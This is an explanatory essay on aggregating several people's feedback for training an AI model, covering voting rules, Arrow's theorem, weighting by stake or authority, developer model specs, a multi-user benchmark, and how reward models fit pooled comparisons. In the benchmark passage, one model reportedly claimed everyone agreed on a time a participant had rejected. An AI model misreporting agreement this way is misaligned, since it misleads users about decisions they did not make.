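A is ahead of both rivals and wins, with B second and C third. Any choice would overrule a majority. Choosing A overrules the four people who prefer C to A, while choosing B or C would overrule five people. Schulze considers keeping the number of overruled voters small an important property of a good method.

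No option beats a Condorcet winner, so no chain of victories can lead to it and no option can be ahead of it. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) uses an argument along these lines to prove that a Condorcet winner is always the only Schulze winner. The Schulze method therefore selects A for the five colleagues, as plain majority comparison does.

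An older and simpler rule picks the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. It also gives A in the seven-person case, and Schulze cites simulations in which it agreed with his method almost 99% of the time. Under the older rule, however, adding near-copies of an option can change the result, and the same option can win even after every voter's ranking is reversed. Schulze proves that his method avoids both problems. For replies written by a language model, resistance to near-copies is probably the more useful of these two advantages. The software project Debian adopted Schulze's method in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and Schulze counts more than 200 organisations that use it today.

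A group of five may seldom need a rule for resolving majority cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a result by the economist Duncan Black. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majorities then never form a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The release plans fit this pattern, running from a full release on Friday, through a partial one, to a month's delay. Three of the five people favour A, so the middle voter's favourite is A.

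The cycle among the seven people can occur only if somebody breaks the pattern. The two who rank C, A, B break it because they most want to wait but consider a partial release the worst choice, perhaps because it means preparing two launches. The encyclopedia also cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a common pattern. Participants who have read each other's arguments may therefore produce fewer cycles than annotators who judge separately.

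### Whether one person's 7 means the same as another's

Rating rules require comparing how strongly different people feel, which ranking rules do not. Bakker and colleagues say they assume, "for simplicity", that participants' ratings are comparable. This assumption may be false, since participant 1 may give a 7 to anything acceptable while participant 4 reserves it for a perfect plan.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing people's utility levels from comparing differences in their utility. Choosing the plan with the highest minimum rating requires comparing levels, such as whether participant 4 is worse off under plan A than participant 1 is under plan B. Choosing the plan with the highest mean rating requires comparing differences, such as whether participant 4 loses more than participant 1 gains when the group moves from one plan to the other.

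To see why, suppose participants 4 and 5 are harsh raters who take three points off everything. Correcting for this turns A's ratings into 7, 7, 7, 5, 5 and B's into 4, 4, 4, 8, 9. A's total is still two points higher, so A still wins by the mean. But A's lowest rating is now 5 and B's is 4, so the winner by the minimum changes from B to A. The mean, by contrast, is sensitive to how much benefit each participant's points represent. If one point from participants 4 and 5 represents 1.3 times as much benefit as one point from the others, B's total under the original ratings overtakes A's, 26.3 to 26.2.

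*An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932) makes the best-known case against comparing satisfaction between people. Observers who disagree about whether a person prefers one thing to another can ask that person or watch what they choose. But asking two people can't settle which of them gets more satisfaction, since each may claim to get more. Robbins also argued that introspection doesn't reveal what another person feels, and that a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction.

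Robbins also imagined someone from another civilisation who claims that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Other people could call this hateful but could not show that it was factually wrong. Robbins concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a value judgment. He was willing to make that judgment, but objected to presenting it as science. Arrow went further and thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so he built his theory on rankings.

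Harsanyi starts from everyday choices, such as trying to give a spare Mozart concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most, which requires comparing the friends' enjoyment. He attributes differences in taste to genes, education and experience, and holds that the same psychological laws connect these causes to everyone's satisfaction. Nobody knows those laws well, so people often get comparisons wrong, especially across cultures, but an error-prone comparison can still be meaningful. Harsanyi accepts that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure others take in an obscure form of abstract art that the observer doesn't enjoy.

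In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends such comparisons, building on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If these increases are equally valuable for everyone, they provide a common unit. A rating scale doesn't measure them, though, because one point may cover a different number of them for each participant.

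Robbins's argument shows that a trainer cannot confirm from the ratings alone that people use the scale in the same way, but the trainer may still be able to make rough comparisons between them. Sen points out that few people would hesitate to say that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. This judgment needs only a rough comparison, and Sen shows that rough comparisons can often support definite decisions. He ranks one option above another only if it is better under every comparison that seems reasonable.

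In the release-plan example, everyone prefers B to C, so B has the higher total whatever each person's points are worth. A's lead over C is secure unless one person's point can be worth more than 4.5 times another's, because participants 1, 2 and 3 gain a total of 18 points and participants 4 and 5 lose a total of 4. A's lead over B can disappear once that ratio reaches about 1.29 (9/7). A trainer who is confident only that no one's point is worth more than twice anyone else's can therefore rule out C, but can't tell whether A or B brings more total benefit.

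Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, later called the dispute's practical implications "very slender". That is fair for the choice between A and C, but the result for A and B depends entirely on how the dispute is resolved. Unlike a trainer with a table of numbers, the participants in a group can ask each other what a 2 would mean in practice.

Sen raises a problem that would remain even if ratings were perfectly comparable. People who have lived with hardship for a long time may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so their reported satisfaction hides how badly off they are. A milder version could occur at work, where a junior colleague whose objections never change anything may rate a bad plan 4. Using the minimum rating, which is supposed to protect the worst-off participant, would then protect somebody else.

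A common partial repair is to normalise the ratings, for example by setting each person's worst plan to 0 and their best to 1.

| | Participants 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Participant 4 | Participant 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Plan C | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.17 |

Normalising removes the effect of harsh or generous rating habits and of using only part of the scale. It also changes the option with the highest mean from A to B. Participant 1's ratings spanned six points and participant 4's only three, but normalising treats these spans as equal. This is right if participant 4 was just using a narrower part of the scale, but if participant 4 really cared less, it discards the information about strength of preference that ratings were supposed to add. In the extreme case, someone who rates three plans 4, 4 and 5 gets as much influence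 as someone who rates them 1, 1 and 7.

Normalised ratings also depend on the list of options. If C drops out, each person's preferred plan scores 1 and the other scores 0, so A wins by 3 to 2. The Borda count has the same weakness because both methods use a person's opinion of a third plan to estimate how much that person cares about the choice between the other two.

### Arrow's theorem and how ratings can avoid it

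Trying other ranking rules would not remove these difficulties. Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a good rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the five conditions in their modern form.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties. |
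| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y. |

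The theorem states that if a finite number of people rank more than two options, no rule for combining their rankings satisfies all five conditions. With only two options, majority voting satisfies all five, so the problem arises only when the assistant offers three or more replies. Arrow called such a rule a "social welfare function", but his rules take rankings, whereas the formulas above take utilities.

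Majority comparison violates social ordering, as the seven-person cycle shows, and the Borda count violates independence. For example, if participants 4 and 5 change their rankings to put C below A, A now beats B by 8 points to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

The Schulze method also violates independence. In the seven-person case, it puts A above C. If everyone moved B to last place but kept their order of A and C, C would win, beating A by 4 to 3 and B by 7 to 0. Black's result keeps majority voting by giving up unrestricted domain, since it covers only groups whose preferences fit along a line. Letting participant 1 decide everything satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

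How serious this is depends mostly on independence, the least obviously appealing condition. Gerry Mackie, cited in the encyclopedia, argues that calling the other alternatives "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 American presidential election, the condition requires that the group's ranking of Gore and Bush not depend on what voters thought of Nader, who was also on the ballot. Similarly, participant 4's opinion of C reveals something about how much they dislike A. The best argument for independence is that rules violating it tend to give people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

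The theorem doesn't apply to the mean, the product or the minimum, because they use information that a ranking doesn't contain. If participants 1, 2 and 3 had rated B at 6 instead of 4, all five rankings would stay the same, but B would win by the mean, 5.8 to 5.0. All three formulas always produce a ranking, respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator. They also satisfy a version of independence, since they compare two plans using only the ratings of those two plans.

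Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when each person rates plans on a numerical scale, if one person's scale can't be compared with another's. Roberts explains that a three-point gap on participant 1's scale can then be judged large or small only against other gaps on the same scale. Those other gaps involve a third plan, which independence does not allow the rule to consider. The rule can therefore use only the order in which each participant ranks the two plans, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

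When ratings can be compared between people, the kind of comparison largely determines the rule. According to Roberts, if only differences in ratings are comparable and the rule must treat everyone alike, adding up the ratings is the only rule that satisfies the conditions. If only levels are comparable, the rule must judge each option by the rating at one fixed position, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest. If worse-off people must also count at least as much as better-off people, that position must be the lowest.

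Even when both levels and differences of utility are comparable, few rules are available. Suppose a group of two considers utilities of 10 and 10 exactly as good as 8 and 14. It must then also consider 10 and 10 exactly as good as 6 and 18, where the gap is twice as large, because the information doesn't show whether a gap is big or small in absolute terms. A rule that gives inequality more weight as it increases needs more information, such as the common zero on which the product of utilities depends.

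Grading avoids Arrow's impossibility with weaker assumptions. Each person labels each option with a word from a shared list, such as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the option with the highest middle grade wins. If the 1-to-7 ratings are read as grades, A's middle grade is 7 and B's is 4, so A wins. The encyclopedia shows that with an odd number of people this rule meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades. The rule doesn't require the distance from "poor" to "acceptable" to be the same for everyone, but it does require the words to mean the same to everyone. If people's standards for awarding them differ too much, an impossibility closely related to Arrow's applies. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out voting by grades.

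The table sets out what a trainer gets from each rule and what it costs, using the five colleagues' ratings.

| Rule | Winner | Who or what it protects | Arrow condition it fails, or comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | Total benefit | Needs comparable differences |
| Product | B | Total benefit, with extra weight on low ratings | Needs comparable ratings and a common zero |
| Minimum | B | The worst-off participant | Needs comparable levels |
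| Middle grade | A | The middle participant | Needs grades with a shared meaning |
| Mean of normalised ratings | B | Total benefit, if everyone cares equally | Fails independence |
| Majority comparison | A | The majority | Fails social ordering |
| Schulze | A | The majority, and the larger majorities in a cycle | Fails independence |
| Borda | B | Broad acceptability | Fails independence |

Neither Arrow's theorem nor the rest of the mathematics determines which of these rules to use. For a single decision about what to post, a group might reasonably prefer the minimum or the Borda count, since all five people have to live with the plan. The majority's enthusiasm is a poor reason to choose A if it puts someone's job at risk, but letting participants 4 and 5 overrule three people who strongly want A is hard to justify if A would only slightly annoy those two.

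The choice of rule may also matter less often than the release plans suggest. In an extra experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared different social welfare functions in their system and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating. One model wrote all the candidate statements, and it was always trying to write something the whole group would accept, so the same statement may often have been best by every measure. The five colleagues choosing a release plan face a harder choice because the assistant wrote one plan that three of them love and two reject, and another that everyone can tolerate.

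## Whose feedback counts, and how much

Every aggregation rule requires deciding how much each person counts. The usual choice is to count everyone equally, which is easy to overlook because it multiplies each rating by 1.

Suppose participant 4 has a weight of w and everyone else has a weight of 1. Plan A gains nine points over plan B from participants 1, 2 and 3, but loses four from participant 5 and 3w from participant 4. B overtakes A by the mean once w passes 1.67, and by majority vote once w passes 2. B already wins the Borda count, and A would win it only if w were below 0.5. These weights don't affect the minimum, because anyone in the group can decide the result with a low rating, however little they count. Counting one person double changes the plan chosen by the mean, so a trainer who does that needs a good reason.

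### Equal votes and unequal stakes

*Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* starts from the idea that each individual's opinion should have equal weight, which it notes political theorists widely consider the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who based the idea on the equal intrinsic worth of all human beings. Equal weights are also practical because nobody has to measure anything or tell a colleague that they count for less. Participant 4 gets one vote whether they are the team's manager or the only person who must work the weekend after a Friday release, and A wins by the mean and by majority vote either way. That result is hard to defend if participant 4 has to work the weekend, because the three people who outvoted them will be at home.

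In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose a different principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, which include everything that helps a life go well, not just money. Strong feelings alone don't raise it, so if participant 1 is passionate about Friday releases but would lose nothing by waiting, their stake is small. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election. Unequal power is already common elsewhere. Towns settle local matters without asking the rest of the country, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares.

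Defenders of equal votes often appeal to equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when stakes differ greatly, equal votes disrespect the people with most to lose by putting them under the control of people who are barely affected. They add that people have more control over their own lives if they have more say in what affects them most.

They also prove a theorem about voting on two options at a time. If each person votes for the option that serves their interests better, and their vote is weighted by how much better it serves them, the results always match a ranking by total interests, so majorities can't form a cycle. If the ratings measured interests, A would beat B by 9 to 7, as it does under the mean. The theorem also covers rules that give priority to people who are worse off. If the ratings are replaced with their logarithms, B wins by 2.01 to 1.68, as it does under the product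 rule.

The theorem gives each participant a separate weight for each pair of options. If plan B would take only an hour of participant 4's Saturday, their stake is large in the choice between A and B and small in the choice between B and C. A single weight for participant 4 across all three plans could not be right for both choices.

Weighting votes by stake can change the result in favor of participant 4, the weekend worker. If the other four participants have equal stakes, B wins a majority vote once participant 4's stake is more than twice a colleague's. A lost weekend could easily matter more than twice as much as a mild preference for releasing early. Being the manager doesn't increase participant 4's stake, although being held responsible for a failed release might.

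Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group that could measure stakes this well would still need a vote to find the best plan, because a stake shows how much a choice matters to someone but not which option they favour. The group may know that the weekend shift matters most to participant 4 without knowing whether participant 4 dreads it or wants the overtime pay.

A more serious problem for a trainer is that stake weights can count the same stake twice. Someone with twice the stake may already show it by placing their ratings twice as far apart. Multiplying that gap by a stake weight of 2 would give them four times the influence. Stake weights therefore suit votes, rankings and thumbs up or down, which don't show how much people care.

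In a small group, power also isn't proportional to weight. With a weight of 3, participant 4 needs only one ally to win any majority vote, and with a weight above 4 they need none. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that a person with one vote has no power against three people with two votes each, and they treat proportionality as a guideline rather than an exact formula. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also defend weighted votes, but they think this version faces serious objections and propose a rival criterion for setting the weights.

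### Expertise on the point corrected

When a question has a correct answer, a participant's knowledge is a good reason to give their feedback more weight. Suppose Friday is equally likely to be 11 or 12 June before five participants answer independently. Four of them, each right 60% of the time, say the 11th, and participant 5, who is right 90% of the time, says the 12th. The four answers alone would make the 11th about 5 times as likely as the 12th ((0.6/0.4)⁴ = 5.06), while participant 5's answer alone would make the 12th 9 times as likely as the 11th. Combining all five gives the 12th a probability of 9/(9 + 5.06), or 64%, although four of the five participants chose the 11th.

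This calculation doesn't apply to wishes. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, partly because he thought they could judge more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this, arguing that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. They accept that experts will have more influence on a discussion, if that influence comes from reasons that persuade the others. They also allow that experts might have more votes when everyone wants the same outcome and differs only in what they know.

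If participant 4 knows from past releases that a Friday launch usually means two days of repairs, the best use of that knowledge is to tell the others before they rate the plans. Some of them may then lower their rating of A. The same applies if participant 4 is the manager and knows about a deadline the others don't. The knowledge doesn't justify counting participant 4's preferences twice in either case.

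Expertise must also add weight only on the point it concerns. If a trainer doubled participant 5's weight on everything because that participant got the date right, B would win by the mean, 4.83 to 4.50, and being right about the date would have determined how much risk the whole team takes.

### Authority over the task

The case for authority is that many groups already have a way to settle disagreements. If the company has made participant 4 responsible for release dates, an assistant that counts votes would overturn an arrangement nobody asked it to change. Participant 4 also has to answer for the outcome. Under strict authority, B wins, and the other four ratings matter only where participant 4 has no preference.

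Deciding by authority doesn't give the weekend worker this help. If participant 1 is the manager and participant 4 works the weekend, strict authority selects A, however badly it affects participant 4. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think a job contract makes this acceptable. They consider the usual defence, that unhappy employees can leave, naive because most people would lose a lot by quitting, and they think experts can still guide a democratically run workplace.

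A manager may have legitimate authority to choose the release date, but that doesn't make them a better judge of whether the assistant explained the plans clearly. Their authority also applies only within the team, so a developer who trains a model for everyone has no reason to give the manager's thumbs-up more weight because they outrank four colleagues. Similarly, Participant 4's lost weekend gives them a strong claim to influence this release, but not the advice that other teams get.

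### What developers' rules say about several users

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes rules on whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, in which every instruction has an authority level and conflicts can arise between OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI announced a revision on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the chain of command is "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits.

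These levels distinguish between kinds of source, and all five colleagues are users, so the levels alone don't put participant 4 above participant 1. The developer could do so by instructing the team's assistant that participant 4 decides release dates, because that instruction would bind the users.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude deals with the case more directly. It allows for several users at once and says Claude should generally follow the operator (the business that deploys it) on how to prioritise them. One user might have authority over a project's design and another over its resources, as in a human organisation. Authority over a task is narrower than general seniority and easier to justify, but the operator still has to decide who gets it.

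Both companies' rules concern instructions, so a trainer can use them to decide whether the assistant should obey participant 4 about the date, but not how much participant 4's thumbs-down should count in training.

### Whether models follow a stated hierarchy

Yang and colleagues tested whether models can apply such rules once somebody has written them down. In symbols, the weighted total that their assistant should maximise when it chooses an action a is

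w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

Each of the N users has a measure U of how good the action is, and a weight w of zero or more. The team's benchmark, Muses-Bench, sets the weights and rules in advance for three kinds of office task.

| Scenario | What the assistant must do | How the weights work |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Carry out requests that may conflict, such as a chief executive's order to halt a project and an engineer's request to continue it | Higher authority always wins a conflict |
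| Access control | Give restricted information to authorised users and refuse everyone else | A list names the authorised users, whatever their rank |
| Meeting coordination | Find a time that suits all required participants | Everyone has equal weight, and the time must suit all required participants |

In the first scenario, authority runs from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive, and the model is instructed to give priority to the higher number. An automatic check counts how many valid requirements, such as a 100-word limit, the reply meets. Nearly all of the 26 models did worse when the requests conflicted.

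| Model | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The strongest models lost less, and GLM-5.3 lost only three points. The drop may not come entirely from confusion about whom to obey. In a follow-up, four models received only the top-authority users' requests, one at a time. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by about 6, but GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse. For those two, the other users' messages were apparently not the main obstacle.

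Another variation gave the highest authority number to the person with the most junior job title, and the prompt explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models performed well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly relied on titles. If participant 4 were a junior engineer in charge of the release, a model that relied on titles might follow a more senior colleague's feedback instead.

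Keeping track of separate people was the larger problem in meeting coordination. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser with everyone's calendar answered for the whole group, under the same constraints. In one failed run, a participant wrote that Wednesday at 10:30 was impossible, and Llama-3-70B announced that everybody had agreed on that time.

Muses-Bench tests whether models obey a stated policy. Yang and colleagues leave to future work whether a model can combine preferences fairly when nobody has fixed the weights. The users are simulated, so nobody in the tests resented the hierarchy or had a reason to challenge it. Yang and colleagues call their fixed ranking "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They want real systems to derive authority from explicit rules about ownership, delegation or consent, and to let users contest the assistant's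 decisions, because ranking people by seniority alone could entrench existing power inequalities.

### Counting people or counting clicks

A trainer can nominally give all participants equal weight and still let one of them dominate. Suppose the assistant offers bold and cautious versions of its project updates. Participant 1 picks the bold version twenty times, and each of the other four picks the cautious version once.

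If every click counts the same, the bold version wins 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learns one score for each style would fit these comparisons best by scoring the bold version log(20/4), or about 1.61, higher. One enthusiastic person has then outweighed four colleagues without having any special authority, stake or knowledge.

The fix is to average within each person first and then across people. Participant 1's average is 100% for the bold version and everybody else's is 0%, so the group's average is 20%. In training, the developer can get the same result by dividing the penalty for each comparison by the number of comparisons that person made. Participant 1's twenty clicks then have a total weight of 1, against 4 for the others combined. The best-fitting gap becomes log(1/4), or −1.39, so the reward model now scores the cautious version higher.

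| | Share for the bold version | Score gap, bold minus cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Every click counts equally | 83% | +1.61 |
| Every person counts equally | 20% | −1.39 |

Twenty clicks are better evidence than one of what participant 1 likes, but they add no evidence about what the other four like. But if participant 1 was the only person who checked twenty separate replies for errors, dividing each verdict by twenty would discard most of the information from those checks. One compromise is to cap each person's total weight at, say, three clicks. The cautious version would still win, by 4 to 3, and a frequent rater would count for more than an occasional one.

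Each of these fixes requires the trainer to know which clicks came from the same person. A random label for each person that lasts for one conversation would be enough, so the trainer doesn't need names.

A similar choice arises between groups. If every conversation has the same total weight, each member of a twenty-person group counts a quarter as much as each of these five colleagues. Weighting every person equally instead gives large groups more influence on the model than small ones.

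### Silent participants and absent people

Even with averaging within each person, someone who never clicks has zero weight unless the trainer decides otherwise. If participant 4 is too busy to rate the plans, A's lead over B in the mean grows from 0.4 points to 1.25.

Whether this is unfair depends on why people stay silent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that low turnout can bring equal votes closer to proportionality. For example, if 40% of voters have a lot at stake and the other 60% have little, the minority wins if all of its members vote and just over a third of the majority doesn't bother to. But abstention can also leave important interests out. In a work chat, the silent person may be indifferent, or may be junior, asleep in another time zone or already busy with the problem the others are discussing.

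The assistant can ask participant 4 whether the weekend shift would be a problem rather than guess. OpenAI's revised Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. That passage concerns a single user, but the same caution makes sense for a colleague who hasn't spoken. The assistant could mention that participant 4 might object, without recording this as an objection they have made.

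Some of the people affected can't be asked, such as the customers who would use the new software but aren't in the conversation. A faulty release could harm them more than it harms anyone on the team. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that everyone's interests deserve effective representation in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves where they can, and a trustee should hold the share of power of those who can't, such as future generations or young children. The right trustee is whoever is most likely to judge those interests correctly, who may differ by subject.

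Even a small share for the customers could change the result. A leads B by two points in total, so one extra set of ratings with B more than two points above A would make B the winner by the mean. The result could therefore depend on who fills in those ratings. If participant 4 answers the support calls, they may know best what an outage does to customers, but they also have a personal interest in keeping their weekend free. If they carried the weight of every customer, they would decide the release alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prefer to spread responsibility for future generations over all voters. Similarly, the assistant could describe the risk to customers and ask all five participants to take it into account.

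Absent people are easiest to overlook when everyone present agrees. Suppose the assistant proposes that a sixth colleague, who is on holiday, should take the weekend shift, and all five participants give the proposal a thumbs-up. It wins under any aggregation rule and any weighting of the five, even though the person with the most at stake isn't counted. A trainer who used those five ratings would reward the model for giving unpleasant work to whoever is absent. The sixth colleague can speak for themselves, so the assistant should wait for their answer before assigning the shift, and the trainer should wait for it before treating the proposal as a good reply.

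## How standard reward training settles disagreement

Standard reward training applies an aggregation rule even if the trainer never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under ideal conditions, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's pooled comparisons ranks the replies by their Borda scores. For the five colleagues, this puts plan B first, although three of them prefer plan A.

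### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof assumes that the trainer knows, for every pair of replies, what share of people prefer each one. For a large population, this would take unlimited data. But if five people each rank three plans, their fifteen comparisons give the exact shares, so the theorem covers them too. The proof also assumes that training can set one reply's score without affecting any other. Real reward models compute all their scores from the same parameters, which can cause a separate problem.

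Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument, which runs as follows when every pair is compared equally often.

1. Take a reply and one of its rivals. Let p be the share of people who prefer the reply, and q the share that the current scores predict. Raising the reply's score slightly changes the loss at a rate of q − p, so the loss falls if the model has underestimated the reply and rises if it has overestimated it.
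2. At the lowest total loss, no small change to any score helps. For each reply, the differences q − p must therefore add up to zero across its rivals. The reply's average predicted win rate then equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. Count each reply as tying with itself, which adds the same half-win to the predicted and the actual total. Every reply now faces the same list of opponents. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against each of them, so it must also have a higher Borda score.

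If everyone agrees on the whole ranking, the best-fitting scores move apart without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. This keeps the scores finite, and the theorem still holds. The equality in step 2 is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently.

For the release plans, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The table compares the actual preferences with those the scores predict.

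| Comparison | Share who prefer the first plan | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Plan A's two predictions average 60% and B's average 70%, which are their Borda scores. But all three individual predictions are wrong, and the one for A against B has the wrong winner. B's unanimous win over C raises B's score, and one number per plan can't represent both that win and B's narrow loss to A.

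Training the assistant on these scores then enlarges the difference. By the formula for the idealised case, a score gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds of B over A by about 1.4 when β is 1 and by about 21 when β is 10.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern of rankings, using favourite colours, and calls the Borda winner counterintuitive. A compromise may still be right for the group, but a developer who fits a reward model has usually not decided to favour compromises.

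### How the choice of drafts can decide the winner

Small technical choices can reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting the scores, and treat the dissenting votes as noise. A's 60% against B then counts the same as a unanimous win. The fit now ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first and the team's plan changes.

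The result also depends on which drafts people compare. If the assistant never produces C, only the 60–40 split between A and B remains, and A gets the higher score by about 0.41. If it does produce C, the result depends on how often C appears.

Suppose both drafts in each comparison come at random from the same pool. Against a C draft, B wins 100% of the time and A wins 60%, so B's win rate is 40 points higher. Against an A draft, A ties at 50% and B wins 40%, and against a B draft, A wins 60% and B ties at 50%, so A's win rate is 10 points higher in both cases. B therefore has the higher Borda score only if C, which is nobody's favourite, makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

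Near-copies can push C below that share. Suppose the assistant rewords plan A several times and people split evenly between the versions.

| Near-copies of A added | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |

Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's drafts tend to cluster around a few main answers, and that the number of variants of each is little evidence of what people want. An assistant that often proposes Friday releases would fill the pool with versions of A, and the reward model would then give A higher scores partly for that reason, even though the five participants' opinions had not changed.

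Halpern and colleagues also describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. The method places the replies in a space where similar texts lie close together, then weights each reply by the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other reply. Near-copies split one region, so adding another barely changes the scores.

This gives the decision to whoever defines similarity. Suppose the plans lie on a line from A to C. If B is a tenth of the way along, C has 45% of the weight and B wins. If B is four-fifths of the way along, C has only 10% and A wins. B might be near A if similarity is based on release dates, but near C if it is based on the number of customers at risk. For a dispute within one group, it would be simpler for the trainer to choose a list of distinct options before counting preferences.

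The same fit ranks AI models on the website Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, warn that this ranking depends heavily on which models are compared with each other, and note that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

When each reply's score can be set freely, the Bradley–Terry fit at least respects unanimity, meaning that a reply everyone prefers to another gets the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can fail for linear reward models, which calculate a score by multiplying each feature of the text by a weight and adding up the results. One way to build a reward model is to add such a linear layer to a language model's internal representation.

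Their construction is easier to follow if the two features have names, such as speed and detail.

| Reply | Speed | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 |

Each reply also has a near-copy that is very slightly slower. The copy of the slow reply also has a tiny amount of extra detail. Three people care mostly about detail and a little about speed, so they rank fast above medium and medium above slow. The other two want replies to be as slow as possible and rank the three in the opposite order. All five prefer the copy of the slow reply to the original, the first three because it has more detail and the other two because it is slower.

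The scores that best fit the disputes between the main replies are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A weight of 0.27 on speed alone reproduces these scores exactly, so detail gets a weight of about zero. The copy of the slow reply scores below the original because it is slower, even though all five people preferred the copy. A reward model that could score each reply independently would have given the copy a higher score.

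Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. The limit arises because, when people disagree about a pair of replies, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss. Within this limit, comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features have the most influence on the weights, while a unanimous preference between two nearly identical replies has very little.

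Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. Three voters are enough in both cases. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers of fixed size. All these results show that failures are possible but don't establish how often they happen.

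Unanimity also matters more in a small group. Hollender and Kraiczy note that raters are less likely to all agree on a comparison as their number grows. The five colleagues all prefer B to C, but thousands of annotators may never all agree on anything.

Ge and colleagues showed that every rule that uses only majority verdicts can also violate unanimity when the scores must be linear. They proposed a solution that fills the ranking from the top. The candidates for each place are the replies that a linear model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and the rule chooses the one with the most majority wins. This works if a linear model can represent each person's ranking, but a trainer can't check that without asking for complete rankings.

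Hollender and Kraiczy's fix changes the data but keeps the usual training method. They proved that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all differences have the same length. A trainer can equalise the lengths by rescaling. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. This method can still override a majority's preference, though they doubt that a majority should always win. A rule that strictly follows the majority would switch completely from one side to the other when support passes 50%.

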